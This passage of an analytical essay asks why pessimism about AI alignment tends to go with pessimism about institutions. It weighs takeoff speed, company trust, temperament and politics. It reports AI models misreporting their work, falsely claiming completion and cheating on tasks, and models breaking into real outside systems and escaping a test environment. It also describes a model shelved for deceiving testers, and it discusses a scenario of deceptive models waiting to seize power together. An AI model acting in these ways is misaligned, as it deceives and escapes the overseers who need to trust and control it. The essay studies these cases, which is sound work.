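Shared causes can justify part of the correlation. The most important is takeoff speed, how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Someone who expects a fast takeoff has good reason to be pessimistic about both alignment and institutions. Shared evidence is more complicated. An AI model may misbehave because alignment is hard or because the company was careless, and the more someone blames the company, the less evidence the failure gives them about alignment.

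### Why does takeoff speed matter for both?

Institutions are slow, so fast AI progress could outpace their response. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, and even that would be too long if AI went from human ability to far beyond it in six months.

The effect on alignment is less obvious. Being short of time makes people less likely to finish, but it doesn't by itself make the problem harder.

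A fast takeoff can still increase the amount of alignment research needed. When progress is slow, developers release a slightly better model every few months, see what goes wrong and fix it, so they learn much of what they need by trial and error. If there is a large gap in capability between the last model they can safely correct and the first one they can't, their methods have to work at a level where nobody has tried them. They would need much more theory and testing to be as confident as they would be if progress were slow.

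In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes another problem with speed. He expects that once AI is capable enough, people will have to hand nearly all safety research over to AI systems, which would leave them depending on AI for the kind of work they find hardest to check. This handover would happen very quickly in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software.

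Institutions also affect takeoff speed. OpenAI says it will advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Someone who doubts that countries could agree on this should expect a faster takeoff, and therefore harder alignment, than someone who thinks they could.

This justification depends largely on a fast takeoff being plausible, and it is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold.

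It is also reasonable to expect a slow takeoff. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's private data, but much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Sensible people can therefore disagree a lot about takeoff speed.

### How much difference could it make?

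A made-up example shows how a disagreement about takeoff speed turns into a correlation. Suppose alignment has an 80% chance of being hard if the takeoff is fast and a 30% chance if it isn't, while institutions have a 90% chance of responding poorly if the takeoff is fast and a 40% chance if it isn't. (Here "poorly" means doing little by a fixed standard, because otherwise the difficulty of alignment would count twice.) Suppose also that once we know whether the takeoff is fast, learning whether alignment is hard doesn't change the probability that institutions respond poorly.

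| Credence in a fast takeoff | Alignment is hard | Institutions respond poorly | Both | The two credences multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 24% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% | 42% | 36% |
| 80% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 56% |

Suppose Ines gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and Omar gives it 80%. Both think alignment is 80% likely to be hard if takeoff is fast and 30% likely if it is slow. Ines's credence that alignment is hard is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40%, and Omar's is 70%. Omar is also 30 points more pessimistic about institutions. Since they agree about what each kind of takeoff would be like, their disagreement over which is more likely can explain both gaps, even if neither of them is gloomy or has copied their friends.

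Takeoff speed also makes the beliefs depend on each other within a person. If someone in the middle row learns that alignment is hard, that is evidence of a fast takeoff, so their credence in a fast takeoff rises from 50% to 73% and their credence in a poor response rises from 65% to 76%. In the town that disagreed about its bridge, by contrast, learning about the riverbed gave nobody a reason to think worse of the builder.

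The last two columns show why it is a mistake to multiply the two credences as if they were independent. The person in the middle row should put the chance of hard alignment *and* a poor response at 42%, not the 36% that multiplying gives. The chance of easy alignment and a good response should be 22%, not 16%. A common cause makes it more likely both that everything goes wrong and that everything goes right.

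The mistake grows with the number of steps. If catastrophe needed five things to go wrong, each with a 90% chance in a fast takeoff and a 40% chance otherwise, the person in the middle row would give each one 65%. Multiplying these five probabilities gives 12%, but the correct answer is 30%. Joe Carlsmith's method is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. This avoids the mistake as long as people imagine the earlier steps happening and revise their view of the takeoff accordingly.

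The example assumes that speed matters a lot to institutions, and some pessimists would deny that. Many of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting societies to fail, such as bad incentives, apply at any speed. If someone thinks institutions have a 90% chance of responding poorly in a fast takeoff and an 80% chance in a slow one, moving from Ines's view of the takeoff to Omar's raises their overall probability of a poor response by only 6 percentage points.

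Recent history is a rough test of how much takeoff speed matters to pessimists. AI progress has been visible for years, unlike in the basement scenario Yudkowsky pictured in 2011. If expecting an extremely sudden takeoff had been the main reason for both kinds of pessimism, both should have faded. MIRI became somewhat more hopeful about governments, but no more hopeful about alignment. Its leaders could reply that the last stretch may still be fast, but they clearly have other reasons for thinking alignment is hard.

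### Can warnings fail to come even when progress is gradual?

A fast takeoff would be bad for institutions partly because it might come without warning shots. Members of an online AI safety forum once debated whether a lack of warning shots requires a discontinuity, a sudden jump in what AI can do.

The argument began with the claim that deception probably wouldn't produce a warning shot. If developers miss a model's deception during training and then deploy many copies, the copies might be able to wait and all turn on people at once, leaving nobody able to recover. A critic objected that this assumed a discontinuity, in which AI systems go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover, with no intermediate stage in which people catch them trying smaller deceptions. The critic pointed out that humans constantly deceive each other without being able to take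 over the world.

A third participant replied that no jump is necessary. To take over, an AI must at least be able to seize power, deceive people, and know whether an attempt would succeed. All three abilities could improve gradually. If a power-seeking model learns to deceive people and judge its chances before it can seize power, it will wait until it can win, so the first attempt anyone sees will succeed. The participant compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so their captain may get no warning even though their strength grew slowly.

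The critic accepted the comparison but thought it proved less than it seemed to, because it only rules out *failed takeovers*. Smaller frauds should still come to light. The critic put numbers on this, assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do each kind of damage:

| Kind of warning | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Minor damage, such as a cleaning robot knowingly hiding dust under the rug | 95% |
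| Something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling a company's money | 90% |
| Major harm, such as secretly blowing up a building | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

The disagreement was partly about what counts as a warning shot. The critic included anything that could bring experts to agree on the danger, even a laboratory result. Others counted only serious real-world harm, because they thought evidence of danger would be plentiful and only a disaster would make people take it seriously. They expected small warnings to make institutions slightly more careful, while the critic expected a major change.

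By the end of 2026, the critic's prediction looks fairly accurate. AI progress has been gradual enough for people to notice, and models that are nowhere near able to take over the world have broken into real companies' computers. This doesn't refute the comparison with a mutiny, which was about models that want power and know they should wait. In a related discussion, another forum member thought developers would probably fix the visible failures one by one until the only ones left were in models that were patient and hid them well. The earlier failures would then serve as a warning only to the extent that people were willing to generalize from them.

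Another common cause that emerges from the debate, besides speed, is how well AI can hide what it is doing. A model that is good at hiding its aims is harder to align because it passes researchers' tests for faults, and it also gives governments nothing to react to. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can therefore still have good reason to be pessimistic about both alignment and institutions.

### What does distrust of AI companies add?

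The two beliefs are connected through AI companies, which do alignment research and also decide how carefully to apply it. Someone who thinks the companies are careless will expect them to do both badly. This explains why that person would say alignment *won't be solved*, but not why they would think it needs more work.

Distrust can more reasonably affect beliefs about how hard alignment is through evidence, because much of what outsiders know about advanced models comes from the companies that sell them. Suppose a company announces that its newest model behaved very well in alignment tests. Someone who trusts the company might think this announcement had a 90% chance if alignment is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. If they started at 50%, their credence that alignment is hard should fall to 25%. Someone who thinks the company would have announced the same thing in either case learns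 nothing and stays at 50%.

Something like this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". Greenblatt, who hadn't used it, guessed that it was somewhat but not hugely better than its predecessors. He had expected good behaviour from two earlier models after reading Anthropic's documents about them, and hadn't found it.

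Outside reviewers can reduce the need for trust, but competition limits what they can publish. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Removing it may well have been responsible, since doing so avoids making the race worse. But the public then has to rely on METR's broad conclusions, which people inclined to distrust companies will find less convincing than the evidence itself.

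Distrust justifies the correlation only if it has an independent basis, such as a company's past claims turning out to be exaggerated. A person who dismisses every good test result because they are sure alignment is hard can't cite the lack of good results as evidence that alignment is hard.

### When does blaming the company make alignment look easier?

Distrust has the opposite effect when the news is bad. Suppose now that Ines and Omar both think there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard, but they disagree about a particular AI company. Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that it is careless, and Omar thinks the chance is 80%. For simplicity, suppose the company's model will misbehave if alignment is hard, the company is careless, or both, and will otherwise behave well.

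The model then misbehaves. Ines had given this a 60% chance, because she thought the model would behave well only if alignment was easy (50%) and the company was careful (80%). Her credence that alignment is hard should therefore rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%. Omar had given misbehaviour a 90% chance, so his credence should rise only to 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or 56%.

| | Ines, before | Ines, after | Omar, before | Omar, after |
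|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 83% | 50% | 56% |
| The company is careless | 20% | 33% | 80% | 89% |

Ines still thinks much better of the company than Omar does, but she is now far more pessimistic about alignment than he is. This is the reverse of the usual correlation, and both of them have reasoned correctly. Statisticians call the effect "explaining away". If an investigation proves that the company was careless, Ines's credence that alignment is hard will drop back to 50%, because carelessness is enough to explain what happened. If the investigation clears the company, both she and Omar will be certain that alignment is hard.

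The failure did make each of them more pessimistic about both alignment and the company. People who have heard about many failures will therefore tend to be more pessimistic about both than people who have heard about few. Explaining away matters among people who know about the same failures but began with different opinions of the company.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into the computer systems of real outside organizations during hacking tests built by the same partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up connected it to the real internet. Anthropic tried to explain the incidents away in a letter to Congress, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) quotes as saying they were best understood as a result of this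 mistake "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

A break-in needed both an open connection and a model that went ahead, so the letter's argument fails. It would work if either a faulty set-up or a misaligned model were enough on its own. The faulty set-up explains how Claude reached the internet, but not what it did there. There may have been nothing wrong with Claude's aims if it had no sign that its targets were real, but if it had clear signs and carried on, the set-up is little excuse. We can only tell which happened from the records of what the models did.

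When a failure needs both causes, it is evidence for both, and attributing it to one no longer counts against the other. Suppose a company's model has a 60% chance of causing serious harm after release if alignment is hard and the company is careless, a 10% chance if only one of these is true, and a 2% chance if neither is. Someone who thinks each is 50% likely and then sees serious harm should raise both estimates to about 85%. Disasters after release mostly need both causes, because the model has to have a fault and the company has to miss or ignore it.

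Anthropic's search for such incidents is also evidence about its diligence. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, was too narrow and missed some from tests that also had internet access. The company discovered the fourth incident in August while gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that didn't care probably wouldn't have run the second search or published the result.

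### What did OpenAI's shelved model show?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

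OpenAI had every reason to want an obedient model and ended up with one that deceived its testers, which is evidence that alignment is hard. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had also expected this model to be much better at working without human help. If better models misbehave more when left alone, alignment gets harder as AI improves, though one model can't establish that they do.

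The decision is also evidence that the company is careful. Suppose a serious fault appears 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 30% of the time if it is easy. When one appears, a careful company finds it and holds the model back 70% of the time, and a careless one does so 10% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% on each question and hears that a company has held back a faulty model should raise their credence in hard alignment to 73% and in a careful company to 88%. The same news should make them more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about the company.

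The increase to 88% is probably too large, because a model that lies and ignores its limits is also a bad product, which even a careless company might hold back. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He thought OpenAI was right, but found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. If a careless company would hold back such a model 40% of the time, the credence that OpenAI is careful should rise only to 64%.

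OpenAI had shown some restraint in August, when it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). But the pause didn't stop it from releasing models quickly. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models a couple of weeks later.

On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning before continuing it. Ideally, they would produce a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as other dangerous industries do. OpenAI considers this an aspiration for now, partly because each new level of ability brings new complexity. That is a technical reason for an institutional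 shortcoming, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the shortcoming it excuses.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company had really removed the fault in under two months, that would be evidence that such faults are fairly easy to fix. But Fazl Barez of Oxford, reacting to the shelving, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily solve it. To the public, a model that had learned to pass the tests would look much the same as one that was properly fixed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and this is better evidence that the company is diligent than the new model is that alignment is easy.

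### What did METR's review of Anthropic show?

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its alignment training or safeguards.

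The low risk is therefore almost no evidence that alignment is easy. A toddler with a toy hammer is safe to be around whatever his mood, so his harmlessness is little evidence of how he would behave with a real one. Similarly, a company is mistaken to cite its record of avoiding catastrophe as evidence that its alignment methods work, at least while its models are too weak to cause one.

METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The report may fall short either because Anthropic failed to gather available evidence or because nobody yet knows how to rule out hidden misalignment.

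Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives some support to the view that nobody knows how to align AI. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, may be better at acting covertly, and may change suddenly as they get larger. More diligence would help with these problems but probably wouldn't solve them.

Other evidence points to carelessness. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these examples suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence made it look. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several mistakes the company reported, including leaving some AI agents unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, and directly training a model on misaligned behaviour. Training mistakes also weaken later evidence about the difficulty of alignment. If that model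 misbehaves, it may be because Anthropic trained it badly, and a more careful company might have avoided the problem.

But Anthropic disclosed these mistakes itself. If people judged companies only by the errors they admit, the most open company would look the worst. Anthropic also let outsiders criticize its work. METR's October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, but Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review or remove parts of it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

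Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen a little. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models the company had released by the summer of 2025. By the summer of 2026, the company called the risk low. METR thinks the models are safe mostly because their capabilities are limited, so the rating will probably keep rising as models become more capable, unless alignment methods or safeguards improve too.

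Overall, the review should make people somewhat more pessimistic about how diligent companies are, particularly in monitoring. It should change their beliefs about how hard alignment is much less, because inadequate evidence that a model is aligned isn't evidence that it's misaligned.

### What does the misbehaviour of ordinary models show?

Greenblatt's account concerns publicly available models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he used on long, difficult projects with little supervision. They often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems in their work, and sometimes cheated. One model ran a script to set up new computers, received messages showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. When he later asked about it, the model turned out to know about the failure.

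He tried to fix this with a checklist. The model had to state that it had gone through the whole list before it could finish, but sometimes the statement was false. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Most users would see much less of this, because he deliberately gave the models work at the limit of what they could do. He suspects that training rewarded the models for *appearing* to succeed on tasks where the graders couldn't easily check, and he doesn't think they were carrying out a secret plan.

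Greenblatt treats the misbehaviour as evidence about both how well alignment will go in future and how sloppy companies will be when they are in a huge rush. At first this looks like counting one failure twice. If bad grading caused the problem and a company with more time would have graded better, the failure is stronger evidence about haste than about the difficulty of alignment.

He does have separate evidence about the companies. Anthropic's published descriptions had led him to expect much better behaviour from its models than he found. He attributes part of the gap to his unusual use of them and part to the company relying too heavily on its own measurements, and he thinks commercial bias may explain some of the rest. A misleading description would be the company's fault no matter how hard alignment is. He isn't sure how misleading the descriptions were, so the evidence is modest.

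The best evidence that difficulty is also to blame is Anthropic's strong commercial incentive to fix the problem, since customers don't want to pay for work that a model only pretends to have done. Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models, although he guesses that Anthropic was trying to reduce this. Carelessness is a less likely explanation when a company tries and fails to fix something that costs it money.

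His forecasts may help separate the explanations. In April 2026 he gave a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks that even experts find hard to judge, such as much of the research needed to align superhuman AI. If he is right, visible misbehaviour comes mostly from fixable sloppiness, while the hard part of alignment is checking work that nobody knows how to grade. Companies also have less commercial reason to fix faults that customers can't see, so they could still be partly to blame if those faults persist.

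### How strong a correlation is reasonable?

Takeoff speed justifies a positive correlation between the two kinds of pessimism, and the assumptions in Ines and Omar's first example give a rough idea of its size. Suppose people's credences in a fast takeoff typically differ from the average by 20 points (a standard deviation of 20). This alone would make their credences about alignment and about institutions each typically differ from the average by 10 points, in the same direction. If unrelated reasons spread each credence by another 10 points, the correlation will be 0.5. If they spread each credence by 20 points instead, it will be 0.2.

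Disagreement about how well AI can hide its aims would also strengthen the correlation, as would well-founded distrust of companies' good news. Well-known failures weaken it when carelessness and the difficulty of alignment are rival explanations for them. Cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, where a company finds a serious fault and acts on it, weaken it too. A moderate positive correlation is therefore reasonable, but it would be surprising if these links justified a nearly perfect one.

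Researchers could test how much of the real correlation comes from views about takeoff speed by asking people how fast they expect takeoff to be and comparing those who give similar answers. If alignment pessimists in each group are no more pessimistic about institutions than alignment optimists, views about takeoff speed explain the correlation. If they are still much more pessimistic, they must have some other reason, which may or may not be a good one.

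## Do temperament and political outlook explain it instead?

Temperament probably explains a modest part of the correlation. People who think one danger is serious tend to think others are too, and people who distrust the authorities tend to see more risk. Both tendencies are weak, though, and researchers have measured them mostly among students and online volunteers. Politics is a less reliable explanation, because distrust of government can make people either more or less worried about AI.

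### Are people who worry about AI just pessimists?

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog about why alignment could be hard. She noted that opinions ranged from the view that "misalignment risk is essentially made up and incoherent" to near certainty that AI would kill everyone. She added that most people's arguments relied on intuitions they found hard to put into words.

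Cotra listed five questions on which optimists and pessimists tend to disagree. Four are mostly technical, such as whether AI systems will have long-term goals at all and whether they could keep each other in check. The fifth is about institutions. Optimists doubt that people would deploy a model with a significant chance of being misaligned, while pessimists expect competition to push them into it. She evidently thought that each person usually took the same side on all five questions.

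Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety for many years, wrote in the comments that he suspected the disagreements came "top-down", from a general inclination towards optimism or pessimism, rather than "bottom-up", from separate judgements about each question. People who worried about misalignment also seemed to worry about other dangers from AI, including what he called human safety problems, in which people rather than machines go wrong. If people had judged each danger separately, he would have expected somebody to say that alignment will be easy and we should therefore work on the other dangers, but he couldn't think of anyone who had.

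Several people offered counterexamples. Buck Shlegeris knew people who expected alignment to be fairly easy and worried about "humanity sometimes being really bad at technically easy problems." Dai asked why he hadn't named them. Five years later, Shlegeris was close to being a counterexample himself, because he had become more optimistic about the technical problem and more pessimistic about AI companies.

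Another participant expected humanity to solve alignment and then lose most of what the future could offer through poor coordination. This person still thought that more effort should go to alignment, because it seemed more tractable than coordination. Dai had been looking for people who drew the opposite conclusion, so he could easily have overlooked this one. A third, posting as bmg, had been in at least the 75th percentile for pessimism in a recent survey on AI risk but was unusually optimistic about alignment. (bmg added that a broader idea of what counts as an existential risk might explain the high score.)

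The replies show that some people hold mixed views, but this barely weakens Dai's main claim. If temperament influences people's views without determining them, many people will still hold mixed views. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between the two kinds of pessimism, about a third of people would be in the more pessimistic half on one question and the more optimistic half on the other.

Dai's argument has a larger gap. Worries about different dangers from AI could go together because they share a cause other than temperament. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful within a few years has good reason to worry about misalignment, dictators and ordinary human folly. Testing for temperament would require asking about dangers unrelated to AI. Dai had the impression that optimism and pessimism extended to other topics, and he suggested surveying researchers to check.

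Such a survey could help to separate the explanations, because they predict different answers.

| Explanation | Are people who think alignment is hard also more worried about asteroids? | Do they expect little of both governments and companies? | Would they expect more of institutions if they learned that alignment is easy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political outlook | No | Mainly of whichever one their politics distrusts | No |
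| A shared cause, such as a fast takeoff | No | Yes | Yes |
| A higher standard | No | They make the same forecasts as others but judge them more harshly | Their verdicts would improve, but their forecasts wouldn't |

### Do people who fear one danger fear others?

Research on other hazards gives some idea of how strong a general tendency to see danger might be. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people about 33 hazards, including nuclear power, vaccinations, bicycles and asteroid impacts, but not AI. Participants rated each hazard's risk to their country and their confidence in the authorities regulating it, both from 1 to 7. About four in ten participants were Americans recruited online, and the rest were students in Germany and the Netherlands.

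Differences between the hazards accounted for 29% of the variation in the risk ratings, since nearly everyone thinks nuclear weapons are riskier than bicycles. Differences between people accounted for another 16%, because some participants rated almost everything as riskier than others did. That 16% is about 23% of the variation that remains after leaving aside the differences between hazards (16 out of 71). The average correlation between people's ratings of any two hazards should therefore be about 0.23.

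The general tendency exists, but it is weak. Some of it may reflect a habit of choosing high numbers rather than temperament. However, hasty answers make correlations look smaller than they are. If hasty answers accounted for 40% of the remaining variation, the true correlation would be about 0.38.

Temperament alone can produce a strong correlation between the two kinds of pessimism only if it strongly influences both. If nothing else connects them, their correlation is the product of their correlations with temperament, so two beliefs that each correlate 0.5 with temperament would correlate only 0.25 with each other. For them to correlate 0.5, temperament would have to account for half of the variation in each, which seems like a lot for people who have spent years studying the subject.

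However, temperament may matter more for AI than for bicycles, because people have plenty of experience with bicycles and none with superhuman AI. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by an alignment researcher who used to study the neuroscience of bias, argues that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. In typical experiments on political arguments, people rate an argument that suits them about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. This effect is modest, but people may also favour evidence that suits them in what they choose to read and later remember, so the effects can build up.

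People's choice of reading could by itself push their views well apart. A meta-analysis cited in the essay found that people pick nearly twice as many items that support their view as items that oppose it. Suppose the published evidence on alignment is evenly balanced, and each article shifts a reader's odds by a factor of 1.2 toward its conclusion. A gloomy reader who starts at 50% and reads eight gloomy articles and four cheerful ones will end up 67% confident that alignment is hard. A cheerful reader with the same starting point and the opposite habits will end up at 33%, even though neither has misjudged any article. If they choose articles about governments in the same way, their opinions of institutions will end up just as far apart.

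The bias can favour optimism as well as pessimism. According to the essay, people may want to look forward to a bright future, or may be attached to seeing themselves as brave enough to face doom. Knowing more about the subject doesn't usually reduce the bias, because it also gives people more ways to defend what they already think.

### Does distrust of the authorities make people see more danger?

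Participants who had more confidence in the authorities tended to see less risk. Pauer and colleagues averaged each person's answers across the 33 hazards and found a correlation of −0.22. The same person also tended to see slightly less risk in the hazards whose regulators they trusted more (a standardized effect of −0.16). The strength of the link varied widely from one hazard to another.

Some of this link probably comes from the standard people use to judge the authorities. Climate change had the highest average rating for risk, at 6.0, and the lowest for confidence in the authorities, at 2.6. Participants may have had little confidence in climate regulators because they thought the problem was enormous and the response too small. Like Dina's view of AI institutions in the earlier example, that would be a judgement about whether the response is adequate, which people can make without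 having a suspicious temperament.

Pauer and colleagues found that trust in the authorities went with lower perceived risk slightly more strongly among people who felt knowledgeable (−0.18) than among those who didn't (−0.15). They were repeating, with many more people, a 2000 study of 90 students in which Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found the link only for hazards the students felt they knew little about. The earlier result suggested that AI experts might be fairly immune to the effect. Feeling knowledgeable is different from being an expert, so we can't conclude much about AI researchers from the newer result, but we can't assume that they are immune.

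It is also unclear whether trust in institutions shapes perceived risk or the reverse. With genetically modified food, which Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon studied in 2005, someone who trusts the food regulator may conclude that the food is safe, but someone already comfortable with the food may think well of a regulator that allows it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, cite evidence that trust affects perceived risk, but say the influence could also run the other way. In that case, trust and perceived risk might both just express how favourably a person views the technology.

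Psychologists use the term "affect heuristic" for judging a technology's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. Because of this heuristic, the riskier something seems to people, the less useful it seems. According to *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, people have rated motorcycles and nuclear power as very risky with few benefits, and antibiotics and vaccinations as highly beneficial with little risk. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad et al., 2020) found the same pattern in areas as different as health and money, whether people judged risks and benefits together or separately.

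A general dislike of AI could lead someone to think that the technology is dangerous, its makers careless and its benefits small. This may describe part of the public, but such a dislike probably doesn't explain the views of the best-known pessimists. Most of them think the benefits of aligned AI would be enormous, and MIRI's founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

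Surveys can't show which way the influence runs. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that most of its studies provide little evidence about causes, and that researchers should run more experiments. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes one such experiment, about health. The researchers made one group trust science more than another (average ratings of 4.5 and 3.8, almost half a standard deviation apart), but the two groups were about equally afraid.

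This makes a large effect of trust on fear unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Even if the correlation of −0.22 were entirely due to trust reducing perceived risk, changing trust by half a standard deviation would change perceived risk by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment with about 1,440 people would miss an effect that small about half the time. Trust in science may also work differently from trust in a regulator.

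More trust can even go with more perceived risk. In a survey about illegal file-sharing, *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* found that people with more trust in the industry and its regulators saw file-sharing as riskier. One possible reason is that competent enforcers are more likely to catch people. The same could happen with AI, because the leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe. People who trust those leaders would have reason to worry, and people who distrust them might dismiss the warnings as marketing and be more optimistic about alignment.

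Recent surveys about AI don't resolve this. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* measures trust in regulators by asking whether people feel comfortable entrusting data about their use of AI to the central government. Someone could be comfortable with that and still doubt that the government could stop a dangerous model. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, which surveyed people about medical AI, found that those who saw more risk had less trust but, unexpectedly, tended to have a more favourable attitude. Neither result shows whether people who distrust regulators expect alignment to be hard.

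### Does distrust of government explain pessimism about AI?

The reader JWS proposed a political explanation in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. According to JWS, the San Francisco Bay Area community where much of AI safety developed was full of libertarians who loved technology and thought governments ineffective as a matter of philosophy, so they assumed governments wouldn't do anything about AI. JWS admitted that this was too broad a stereotype and also blamed other things, such as the assumption of a very fast takeoff.

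Barnett answered that he broadly shared this background but had drawn the opposite conclusion. Libertarians usually complain that governments regulate new technology too much, so they should expect governments to regulate AI, though not necessarily well. He quoted Yudkowsky, who had once complained that society was too cautious about technology because a few visible deaths from too little regulation counted for more than "the many silent deaths of regulation". JWS replied that they didn't disagree much, but still thought a lot of early work on AI safety had assumed no political reaction.

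A libertarian who blames the Food and Drug Administration for delaying a medicine has to explain why the same government would let AI companies do as they like. One answer, from Yudkowsky's account of incentives, is that regulators act to avoid blame, and nobody would be left to blame them for human extinction.

A more serious problem for the political explanation is that libertarian distrust accounts only for pessimism about institutions. It gives no reason to think alignment is hard, and a love of technology should make people think it is easy. Politics could still contribute to the correlation through the community. If people around MIRI got their pessimism about alignment from its founders and their distrust of government from their friends, they would hold both beliefs while most outsiders held neither. The two beliefs would then form one of the "packages" that Converse described in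 1964.

Another psychological tendency works against the usual correlation. People sometimes play down a problem because they dislike the proposed solution, a habit that Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named "solution aversion" in 2014. For example, someone who hates carbon taxes may doubt that the climate is warming very much. Likewise, someone who hates regulation may be drawn to the view that alignment is easy, because hard alignment would seem to call for a lot of regulation. Distrust of government would then go with optimism about alignment.

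Suppose that 100 people dislike regulation and 100 don't mind it. Among those who dislike it, 90 expect the government to handle AI badly and 30 think alignment is hard. Among those who don't mind it, 40 expect the government to handle AI badly and 60 think alignment is hard. If nothing else connects the two beliefs, their correlation is about −0.16.

Which tendency is stronger probably depends on what solution people have in mind. When MIRI hoped to solve alignment through its own research, a libertarian could think the problem was extremely hard without concluding that governments needed more power. Now that MIRI is asking governments to halt AI development worldwide, the same belief has political consequences that libertarians would welcome much less. If solution aversion matters, libertarians who first heard about alignment after 2023 should be less worried about it than those who heard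 about it earlier.

Donald Trump first reacted to the issue, in the autumn of 2026, by calling it a hoax and rejecting almost any guardrails. This looks like solution aversion, but he may have sincerely seen little danger, in which case rejecting regulation was consistent with his beliefs.

People can also avoid the conclusion that governments should have more power by accepting that alignment is hard but deciding that regulation wouldn't work. A researcher who has worked on alignment for ten years will find this easier than deciding that the problem was never serious, while a legislator who first heard of it last month will find it easier to dismiss the danger. A dislike of regulation could therefore make the researcher pessimistic about both alignment and governments, but make the legislator optimistic about alignment.

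JWS associated a libertarian outlook with the circle around MIRI, yet MIRI now advocates one of the largest government interventions anyone has proposed. For MIRI's leaders, at least, their view of the danger seems to have outweighed any dislike of regulation.

### How should we weigh two beliefs from one source?

If one disposition led an expert to believe both that alignment is hard and that institutions will fail, the second belief can be a reason to doubt the first. Someone who hears the expert state both may instead feel that the second supports the first.

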